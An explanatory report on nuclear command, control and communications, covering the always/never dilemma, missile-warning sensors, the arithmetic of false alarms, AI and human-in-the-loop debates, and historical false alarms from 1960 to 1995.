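# Nuclear command and control as a system of people and machines

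## What a nuclear command and control system is

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over a state's nuclear weapons, from their daily care to the decision to fire them. Leaders exercise that authority through a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which consists of equipment, communications, procedures and people. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not confirm that it has them. Each needs a way to learn of an attack, decide how to respond and get an order to its forces.

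In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes command and control as the President's "exercise of authority and direction" over nuclear operations, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as the means of exercising it. People often confuse the two, but a president in a bunker with no working link has full authority and no way to use it. A working transmitter will also carry a false order as readily as a true one, which is why so much of NC3 consists of codes and checks.

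The American system has more than 250 components, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). These include satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, undersea cables and ordinary telephone lines. Separate programmes added the components over decades without an overall design. Much less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), written after a workshop of fifty specialists, reports that national systems differ in technology and governance and share no performance standards. It adds that most researchers study these systems from outside, so secrecy limits how much they can claim.

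The US military divides the work into five functions. Force management means assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring means gathering and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation before any use. Force direction means carrying out the decision, which may be an order to launch, to stop, or to disable or destroy weapons. The same five headings appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5119.01C* (2007), an instruction on running the system. The first three functions go on every day in peacetime, so much of what a leader would rely on in a crisis is in place before it starts.

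### The chain from sensor to weapon

A retaliatory strike involves six successive steps. A leader who chose to strike first would start at the third. The division of labour described below is the American one.

| Link | Who does the work | What the work is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Machine | Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch within minutes; radars later pick up the missiles in flight |
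| Assessment | Both | Computers combine and display the data; a commander judges whether an attack is under way |
| Leader | Person | The President hears advisers over a secure conference and decides |
| Order | Both | Officers turn the decision into a coded message; networks carry it to the forces |
| Crew | Both | Crews check the message with cryptographic equipment and carry out the launch procedure |
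| Weapon | Machine | Guidance and arming mechanisms take over, though a leader can still recall a bomber |

People and machines work most closely together in the first two links. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook, divides these links into four steps. Surveillance collects reports from sensors around the world. Correlation combines those reports with one another and with intelligence. In the warning step, staff watch automated displays and confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the data are valid. Assessment depends partly on the sensors and partly on the judgement of the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that use different physics should report the same event to support that judgement.

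A leader may have only minutes for the third link under launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it arrives. In other crises, Shanahan notes, there may be days or weeks.

Only the President can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) lists the people who might receive the President's decision first: the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of Strategic Command (the command in charge of US nuclear forces), the colonel on duty in the Pentagon's command centre, or a senior officer aboard an airborne command post. The decision then goes to the forces as an emergency action message.

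At the fifth link, the military treats the crew as something to test and measure. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that includes a reliability figure for crews, the probability that they will receive a valid message and take every action needed to commit a weapon. The same instruction governs how the armed services measure the reliability and accuracy of the weapons. So although a person does the work at this link, that person's job is mainly to be fast and accurate, and the judgement is supposed to have been made higher up.

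### The always/never requirement

Every link must meet two conflicting demands, which Feaver (2017) called the always/never dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thought a first strike could prevent retaliation would have a strong reason to try one. They must also never go off by accident or without authorization, because a single detonation might start an escalation that no one could stop.

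Safeguards against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon can also block authorized use. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the correct code. If an attack cuts the line that would have carried the code, the legitimate crew cannot use the weapon. Crews must also reject any message that fails authentication, including a genuine order that arrives garbled. US warheads contain sensing devices that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, acceleration and changes of altitude of a real delivery. A fault in such a device could stop a properly launched warhead from detonating. Measures to ensure that weapons can be used when ordered carry the opposite risk. Pre-delegation, or giving subordinates authority in advance for defined circumstances, protects against an enemy who kills the leader first. Feaver warned that it also raises the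 chance that someone will use a weapon in the confusion of battle.

Arithmetic shows why it is hard to stop more improper orders without also stopping more proper ones. Suppose a check stops 99 in 100 improper orders and mistakenly stops 1 in 100 proper ones (the figures are invented), and that two such checks err independently. If an order must pass both, only 1 improper order in 10,000 gets through, but about 2 proper orders in 100 fail. If passing either is enough, only 1 proper order in 10,000 fails, but about 2 improper orders in 100 get through. Better equipment can lower both error rates, but with equipment of a given quality, the designer has to choose which to lower.

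US practice uses both arrangements. Harvey describes a rule that two people must be present for any work involving warheads, which puts human checks in a row, and a policy to provide two physically distinct communication links between the President and the forces, which puts channels side by side. The sums above are also correct only if the checks err independently. A single fault that defeats both checks, called a common-cause failure, can make two checks little better than one.

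In Feaver's terms, the hardware (the locks) matters less than the software (the rules about who holds the codes), and the software matters less than the "wetware" (the people who follow the rules or don't). Past reviews of the US system found that units had invented work-arounds for cumbersome procedures, and that their superiors did not properly understand the effects. Tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to work around them, so a strict rule can be a weaker safeguard in practice than on paper.

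Other states strike the balance differently. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) compares them by when they give their forces the physical ability to fire, regardless of their rules about authority. British missile submarines carry everything they need to launch, even in peacetime. Pakistan seems to keep its weapons under tight central control in peacetime but would probably hand over the ability to fire early in a war with India, since it could not count on its communications surviving. China appears to wait much longer, possibly until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike. These are inferences from open sources, and Narang presents several of them as hypotheses. If communications fail, a force that needs a central command to fire cannot do so (it "fails safe"), while a force whose crews already have the ability can still fire (it "fails deadly"). Arceneaux,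 of the University of Colorado, argues that states which hand over the ability early in a crisis endanger stability between nuclear rivals.

A launch can satisfy both halves of the always/never requirement and still be a mistake. For example, a president could properly order a launch, and crews could execute it flawlessly, in response to an attack that is not happening. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) urges designers to put more weight on also avoiding "ill-informed or unwise" use.

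### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automation usually describe the human as "in the loop," "on the loop" or "out of the loop." The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the first phrase to a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon system needs an operator to select and authorize the specific targets it engages. A human on the loop can stop an automated action, but the action does not wait for approval. When the human is out of the loop, the machine acts without any human involvement.

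These definitions suit a single weapon that picks a target and fires. A nuclear chain has many such loops, so a human can be in the loop at one step, on the loop at another and out of it at a third. Software may turn raw radar returns into tracks without anyone's approval. A technician may watch that software and override it. A commander has to vouch for the warning before it counts as an attack. Even "selecting the target" is unclear here, because a president may choose among options whose individual targets planners and intelligence analysts settled long before.

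A human can make the final decision while machines shape most of the information behind it. Shanahan's main worry about artificial intelligence is that leaders may not know it has influenced their picture of events, particularly when it is used in intelligence or conventional military systems outside NC3. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations.

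Taking people out of the launch sequence altogether has been technically possible for decades. Feaver told the Senate that every generation of strategic leaders had thought this foolhardy, though the Soviet Union automated part of the retaliation process with a system called Perimeter.

### SAGE and the beginnings of automation

Partial automation is nearly as old as the threat of nuclear attack. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic, where they could fly under the beams of widely spaced American radars. The Air Force responded with SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which developed it, radars sent their detections over telephone lines to a regional direction centre. A computer there merged the detections into tracks and guided fighters and anti-aircraft missiles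 towards the bombers. The first of these computers went into operation in July 1958, and the full system had 24 direction centres. SAGE controlled air defences and had no role in ordering a nuclear strike.

The reason for automating was speed. The narrator of an Air Force film explains that in a mass raid, the attackers could arrive before the defenders had worked out the bombers' tracks (transcript, Computer History Museum, 2017).

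The designers thought carefully about what to leave to people. *Sage*, a 1957 description by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, included a section called "The Man in the System". It left tactical judgements to the operators, above all identifying aircraft and committing weapons. More than a hundred Air Force personnel worked in each centre, most of them at consoles wired to the computer. But the computer also determined what they saw by filtering the air picture for each console, and it could force an urgent display onto the screen. A small second tube could show an operator why the machine had rejected a command. By the Pentagon's later definition, these operators were in the loop for firing, but at best on the loop for producing the picture on which they based that judgement.

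SAGE became fully operational in 1963. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had by then moved from bombers to missiles. Some sites still stayed in service until 1982.

SAGE ran on fixed rules. Programmers wrote each of the 75,000 instructions in its air-defence program, and an engineer could in principle trace any output back to the instructions that produced it. A machine-learning system instead forms its rule by adjusting a large number of internal values until its outputs fit example data. No one writes that rule down, so it is much harder to inspect the rule or to predict how the system will behave on inputs unlike its examples.

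## How sensors and computers detect an attack

The missiles that made SAGE obsolete also left much less time to work out what the sensors had detected. Early radars could give hours of warning of a bomber raid. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile attack and only a few minutes for an attack from submarines.

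*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how the US system uses those minutes. It draws on a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Newer equipment may have replaced some of what the instruction covers, but its division of the work into three tasks would fit any state's warning system. Detection means picking out a launch from background such as aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens anyone the system protects. Notification means getting the result to the command centres.

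### From exhaust plume to radar track

An infrared sensor in orbit 36,000 kilometres up can detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. The United States has used satellites for this since about 1970 and now relies mainly on a constellation called the Space-Based Infrared System. One satellite can give only the direction of a hot spot, so fixing its position in three dimensions takes two satellites viewing it from different angles. Under the 2011 instruction, regional coverage counted as fully capable only where two satellites could watch the whole area. A ground station in Colorado turns the raw data into event reports. The sensors also detect other sources of heat, such as the afterburners of jet aircraft.

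The bright plume disappears when the engines burn out, a few minutes after launch. Ground radars do most of the tracking once the missile rises above their horizon. A radar sends radio pulses and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction and speed. The main American warning radars are in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. They also track satellites, and a warning radar can mistake a space object for a missile. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

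Radar coverage is thin to the south. Hays notes that the United States closed radars in Texas and Georgia that had faced that way. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partly in orbit and could approach from the south. Satellites would probably still detect the launch, but there might be no radar to confirm it. A type of sensor can also have gaps and still be rated "green", because the instruction requires it to cover only 75% of the threat area.

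Separate detectors, most of them aboard GPS satellites, register nuclear explosions. They provide the strongest evidence of an attack, but only after the first weapon has gone off, which is too late for launch on warning.

### What computers do and what officers add

Computers carry out most of the steps leading to the first alert. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes software that raises an alert automatically when a reading crosses a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. The software also calculates each missile's trajectory, likely impact point and time to impact, and compares the track with intelligence databases.

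Some of the automatic work is routine. Each sensor report travels over both a fast link and a slower one built to survive an attack, so the receiving computer has to delete the second copy. The instruction also warns of an error called a double release, in which a warning site reports one missile under two track numbers, making it look like two missiles to anyone further up the chain.

Early in a missile's flight, the predicted impact point is a wide area because the short stretch observed so far fits many possible paths. In March 1980, Odom told the US national security adviser that officers had convened a conference over launches from the Kuril Islands (Odom, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980). Such launches were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

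Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the present American system as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and operators interpreting the results. The operators mostly add knowledge that the sensors cannot supply, such as which launches a government announced in advance and whether there is a political reason to expect an attack. Hayes reports between 6 and 20 missile launches in a quiet shift at the Colorado ground station, and in recent wars combatants have fired hundreds in a day. Because these are real missiles, correctly detected, the officers' usual problem is to work out whose missile it is and where it is going.

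Officers can also correct the machines. The instruction requires a site in the regional warning network to cancel any false report it sends at once, by data message and by voice, and allows it to shut down its outgoing feed if the errors continue. If data lines or the central computers fail, staff at sensor sites read their reports aloud in a set format.

The commander of NORAD then assesses whether North America is under attack. Strategic Command assesses attacks on US spacecraft, and steps in for any regional commander who cannot make an assessment. The instruction refers to earlier events "assessed as YES", which suggests that at least some of these judgements are given as a short verdict without a probability. An officer still has to weigh probabilities to reach that verdict, which is less intuitive than it looks.

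### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology relies on sensors that detect different physical signals. The satellite's infrared sensor detects heat and the radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight that triggers a false alarm from the satellite should not trigger one from the radar.

Accounts differ on how strictly the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, say that two sources must confirm an attack before retaliation. Yet the 2011 instruction allows a single sensor site to notify the command centres, and Hays thinks that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the President. These accounts fit together best if one sensor can start the process and agreement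 from another kind of sensor raises confidence in the assessment. The rule shapes what officers report, but it probably does not limit what the President may order, since only the President can authorize a launch.

### What an alarm is worth

A worked example shows how much a second sensor can add. All the numbers in it are invented.

Divide time into ten-minute windows. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given window, before anyone looks at a sensor, is 1 in 10 million. Statisticians call this starting figure the prior. A satellite system detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm in 1 window in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the attack is real:

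chance of attack = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

At these rates, about 1% of alarms come from a real attack. The satellites rarely err in any one ten-minute window, but a year contains about 52,600 such windows, so they give a false alarm about once every two years. A real attack comes about once in 190 years.

Suppose the system also has a radar that detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm in 1 ten-minute window in 1,000, or about once a week. If its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, an alarm from both raises the chance of attack to about 91%. Without the satellites, an alarm from this radar would mean a chance of only about 1 in 10,000. The radar adds so much to the satellites' warning because, if their errors are independent, both would hardly ever give a false alarm in the same window.

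If instead a fault that sets off the satellite alarm also sets off the radar alarm half the time, the chance of an attack when both go off is only about 2%.

The last example again uses the satellites alone but assumes a severe crisis, in which the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000. A single alarm now means about a 91% chance of an attack. The table counts the cases in 10 billion windows.

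| Situation (invented numbers) | Real attacks that raise the alarm | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, satellites alone | 990 | 100,000 | About 1% |
| Peacetime, satellites and independent radar | 980 | 100 | About 91% |
| Peacetime, satellites and radar with a shared fault | 980 | 50,000 | About 2% |
| Crisis, satellites alone | 990,000 | 100,000 | About 91% |

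The crisis and the independent radar each multiply the odds of attack by about 1,000, although the crisis changes only the prior and leaves the equipment the same. People's prior beliefs therefore matter as much as the sensor. If leaders overestimate the prior odds of attack a thousandfold, they will think an alarm means a 91% chance of attack when the true figure is 1%. They also have no good way to check their estimate, because no state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack and there are no past cases to base it on.

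The example leaves out that a crisis can also make the sensors less reliable, because more missiles are in the air and an opponent may be jamming radars or breaking into networks. If the satellites' false-alarm rate rose tenfold in the crisis, the chance of attack after one alarm would be about 50%.

Some historical evidence suggests that tension changes how people treat a launch. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened in the early 1980s, American officers held more than twice as many routine conferences about missile launches as in the late 1970s, and four times as many conferences to evaluate a possible threat, according to figures that Hayes reproduces. Greater suspicion would explain why the threat evaluations increased faster, but the launches may also have become harder to interpret.

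### One fault behind several alarms

The third row of the table shows a common-cause failure. Satellites and radars detect missiles by different physical principles, so using both protects against a sensing fault, such as glare on an infrared detector, but not against a fault in the computers and communication lines they share. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from a training tape and a failed computer chip, and no sensor had malfunctioned.

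Data fusion, in which software combines the readings of several sensors into a single estimate, makes this problem harder to notice. Done well, fusion is better than looking at each sensor separately, because weak signals from several sources can add up to a clear one. But the software has to account for how the sensors' errors are related. A program that treated the two alarms in the example as independent would display 91% when the correct figure was 2%. An officer who saw only the combined figure would have no reason to doubt it, but one who saw each sensor's report might telephone the radar site to check.

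The same issue affects the next generation of American satellites. A former head of Strategic Command called the current ones "big, fat, juicy targets", and the Pentagon is adding larger numbers of cheaper satellites in several orbits. Hays asks how officers should weigh lower-quality data from satellites that have not passed the strict certification for nuclear warning. A mediocre sensor can be very useful, by the arithmetic above, if its errors are independent of those of the other sensors. More infrared satellites would make the network harder to destroy, but they would share some weaknesses with those already in orbit, so they could not fully replace a radar.

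Dual phenomenology also cannot catch mistakes about a launch's purpose. If a country launches a research rocket or a test missile, satellites and radars will both correctly detect it, but someone must still judge what it is for.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

A sensor produces a reading of some strength, and someone has to choose how strong that reading must be to count as an alarm. A small missile launched under cloud looks dimmer than a large one launched in clear sky. Background noise also varies, and the strongest noise looks much like the weakest launches. Because the two overlap, a lower threshold catches more real launches but also causes more false alarms.

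Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers lower the satellites' threshold so that they miss 1 attack in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. If false alarms rise to 1 window in 10,000, there will be about five a year instead of one every two years, and the chance that a single peacetime alarm signals a real attack will be 0.1%. Officers would then dismiss alarms more often, and might come to dismiss them too easily.

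Strategic Command's instruction acknowledges that the rate of false reports can be adjusted, but that no setting can eliminate them. Under the instruction, an operator who releases a report of something that did not happen has made a false report, and one who fails to release a report of a real event has caused a "mission failure".

The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For short-range missiles fired at troops in the field, American commanders chose what they call "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. A false alarm mostly sends soldiers to shelter needlessly, while a missed attack may kill them. For an attack on the United States itself, the instruction requires "unambiguous" information. Hayes considers that standard unrealistic, since real data are nearly always degraded in some way.

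The two warning networks share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in one can spread to the other. In peacetime, an operator on the regional network must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against accidental release. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This saves time but removes a check when people are most likely to believe an alarm.

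The consequences of missing a nuclear attack depend on how many of the target state's weapons would survive it. A state with submarines hidden at sea can retaliate even if its warning system fails completely, so it can set a high threshold for raising an alarm. A state that expects to lose most of its missiles on the ground has more reason to set a low one.

### Russia and China

Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian and American systems as vast Cold War networks that link hundreds of sites on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. Russia has a ring of large ground radars and began launching its current infrared satellites, known as Tundra, in 2015, so it has the equipment for dual phenomenology. It does not publish how many of the satellites still work, so outsiders cannot easily judge its current coverage from space.

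More is public about China. For decades it kept its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack, so it had little need for early warning. The Pentagon believes China is now working towards an "early warning counterstrike", its version of launch on warning. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars with ranges of thousands of kilometres could then probably confirm the launch.

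China's warning network is still small. Defence24's *Launch on warning* cites a July 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders that counts at least seven large radars at six sites. *Launch on warning* also gives estimates of three to five warning satellites, so few that the loss of one could leave the whole system blind. A July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* count, reported in Asia Today's *중국 위성 전력 10년 새 6배*, is higher, at 9 Chinese missile-warning payloads in orbit against 44 American ones. That count came from a public catalogue of space objects and may include experimental payloads that the lower estimates leave out. On either figure, China has far less redundancy than the United States.

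China therefore has two kinds of sensor, but it is uncertain whether its officers must wait for both to agree. Richter and Tom think a firm rule requiring this is unlikely. Researchers at Chinese military institutes have published several designs that merge data from different sensors into one assessment, often with machine learning. These researchers mostly want to make detection faster and more accurate. A 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found more concern with missed attacks than with false alarms, the reverse of the American pattern. Richter and Tom also point to praise for the director of a research office in China's missile force, who had removed security measures that slowed command and control.

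This evidence is indirect. Engineers everywhere write about better detection, and their papers do not show what an officer on duty must do before reporting an attack. Chinese experts have also warned about false alarms. One of them, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom accept that no outsider can be confident either way. They would see a sign of a two-sensor rule if China's software separately assessed the data from each type of sensor, or if its combined assessment served only as advice.

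## False alarms and what people did about them

Declassified American records show what officers did on several occasions when the warning system reported an attack that was not happening. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases come mostly from interviews and journalism, and very little is public about false alarms in the other nuclear-armed states.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The American missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, had been in service for less than a week when it detected the rising moon on 5 October 1960. The moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds to return, and in that time the radar sends out many more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to one of these later pulses will underestimate the delay and place the moon a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile might be.

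Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a secret history from 1975, reports that the system predicted no impact points for these "missiles". NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Engineers then improved the filtering so that the moon would not cause another false alarm.

The lack of a tracking radar at Thule also contributed to the false alarm. The Air Force had wanted a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, and Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes a tracking radar meant partly to reduce them. To stay under a spending cap, the Air Force opened Thule with only search radars. Work on a tracker began in the month of the false alarm and finished the following July.

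Later accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, and notes that some versions have officers calmly checking the equipment while others describe a "sense of panic". In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's deputy commander asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is in New York, an unlikely place to be during a Soviet attack. But that account places the scene in NORAD's bunker under Cheyenne Mountain, which was still years from completion, so its other details may also be unreliable.

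### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre showed a huge Soviet missile attack. The attack looked realistic because it came from software written to simulate one. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the picture matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and did not look like a local glitch. But the headquarters were all showing the output of NORAD's computers, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

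NORAD launched ten fighters. The airborne command post, from which a president could direct a nuclear war, took off without the President. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and after six minutes satellite data had failed to confirm the attack. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. They had an interest in saying so, but they also had access to sensors that showed no launches.

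The usual explanation for the NORAD false alarm, repeated by UPI (2019), is that someone loaded a war-games tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that was testing the warning computers somehow moved onto the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. NORAD's commander wrote in March 1980 that he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

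NORAD made the false alarm possible by testing software on the system that carried real warnings. It had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

The best-known story about that night may have happened on a different date. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates described how William Odom telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Odom called again to say it was a false alarm a minute before Brzezinski was going to ring President Carter. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980 instead, and Odom's own notes from the time have raised doubts about whether it took place as Brzezinski remembered. The story is therefore weak evidence of how close the alert came to the President.

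### Stray twos, 1980

NORAD's computers constantly sent routine messages to other command centres giving the number of missiles launched, normally 000. On 3 June 1980 a faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to twos, and SAC's screens showed 2 submarine-launched missiles on the way, then 200.

SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. In Washington, the airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground, and NORAD launched no fighters this time. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off further action. In the Pacific, another airborne command post took off even though officers had already judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

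NORAD kept the computer running for three days to find the fault, which recurred on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some SAC crews again started their engines, but that officers resolved the alarm without convening a threat assessment conference.

News reports blamed a 46-cent chip. *False Alerts*, a memo that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent Carter that August, identifies two faults besides the bad circuit. The software did too little to detect errors, and NORAD's staff could not see what their computer was sending. They assumed that everyone else had the same display. Brown told Carter that if NORAD had fixed any one of the three faults beforehand, the alerts would either not have happened or have ended sooner.

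As part of the repairs, NORAD installed monitors on its outgoing lines that sounded an alarm whenever a warning message left the building, so that staff could check it. Programmers also added cyclic redundancy codes. The sending computer calculates a short number from the whole message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. This catches the bursts of errors that simpler checks had missed. No one ever worked out what had physically gone wrong in the chip, and the system had 552 circuit boards of broadly similar design.

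### What Petrov did, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite-warning centre when its computer reported five incoming American missiles. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the system had mistaken sunlight for launches. Relations with the United States were very bad, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

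Petrov doubted the alarm because he could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new. He later told the BBC that he was sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes, by which time the missiles should have arrived.

Retellings disagree about what he did in between. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that he did not report the alert up the chain of command. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says that he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction, and he told the BBC the same. These accounts could both be true if he told his superiors that the system had failed but did not report an attack. In that case they knew about the alarm and could have questioned his judgement. He had no means of launching anything, though some popular versions have him refusing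 to press a launch button. His superiors later reprimanded him.

No public record shows what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported an attack. The largest claim about him, made by the Irregular Warfare Center and the political scientist Nathan Orlando, is that they would almost certainly have retaliated, which is much more confident than the evidence allows. His report would have gone to his own commanders, the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Ground radars would have detected real missiles before they landed, and that night they would have found none. The leaders might not have waited for the radars, since they feared an American first strike and waiting would have used up most of the time they had to respond. But in 1979 a far larger false attack reached the top of the American military without causing a launch. Petrov can fairly be credited with stopping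 a dangerous error early.

### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but on a radar screen it could be mistaken for a missile fired from an American submarine. The radar was working properly. Norway had announced the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

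This alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Officers activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike, the only known time this has happened in response to a possible attack, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*. Yeltsin consulted his advisers and concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

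### What stopped the alarms

| Alarm | What exposed the error | Time taken | How far the alert went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | No predicted impact points | Not in the declassified history | NORAD and SAC |
| Test data, 1979 | Satellites and radars reported no launches | About 6 minutes | Fighters and the President's command aircraft took off |
| Faulty chip, 3 June 1980 | Satellites and radars reported no launches | Exact time unclear | Bombers started engines; a Pacific command aircraft took off |
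| Sunlight, 1983 | Petrov's doubt, then the absence of any missiles | 23 minutes, by his account | Headquarters, as a malfunction |
| Research rocket, 1995 | The rocket's path | Under 24 minutes | President Yeltsin |

In every case a person decided not to treat the alarm as an attack, and in that sense human judgement worked. But in four of the five cases, that person had other instruments or a calculated path to rely on. The officers of 1979 and 1980 compared NORAD's output with the sensors, as their procedures required, and a program could have made the same comparison. Only Petrov had to decide before he could check the alarm against another sensor.

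Officers can also resolve alarms about real missiles by checking the missiles' calculated paths. After the Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands in March 1980, officers ended the threat conference within five minutes because both missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, according to a White House report published by the National Security Archive.

The 1960 and 1983 alarms both came from new systems whose designers had not foreseen a natural source of false signals. Wright expects China to encounter similar surprises as it builds its own warning network.

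### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small faults can then combine and spread before people understand them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

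The June 1980 alerts fit this description well. A bad circuit, weak error checks and a blind spot at NORAD together produced a false attack warning, and according to Brown, removing any one of them would have prevented or shortened it.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup equipment and people, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of learning from mistakes. On this high-reliability view, a false alarm that officers catch within minutes shows the safeguards working.

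Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and mostly sided with Perrow. He argued that backups can make a system more complicated, hide faults, and lead people to assume that someone else is checking. He also thought the alerts could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. In his account, officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes, and so avoided asking what was wrong with the design. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that the United States weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation when it began planning in the late 1970s to launch under attack.

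A team of outside computer experts concluded, however, that the June 1980 events could not by themselves have led to an improper use of nuclear weapons. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses a Senate investigation to argue that the false warnings never brought the country close to war. NORAD also learned from the false alarms. It kept its fighters on the ground in June 1980, and after that month's alerts it got the separate test computer it had previously been refused.

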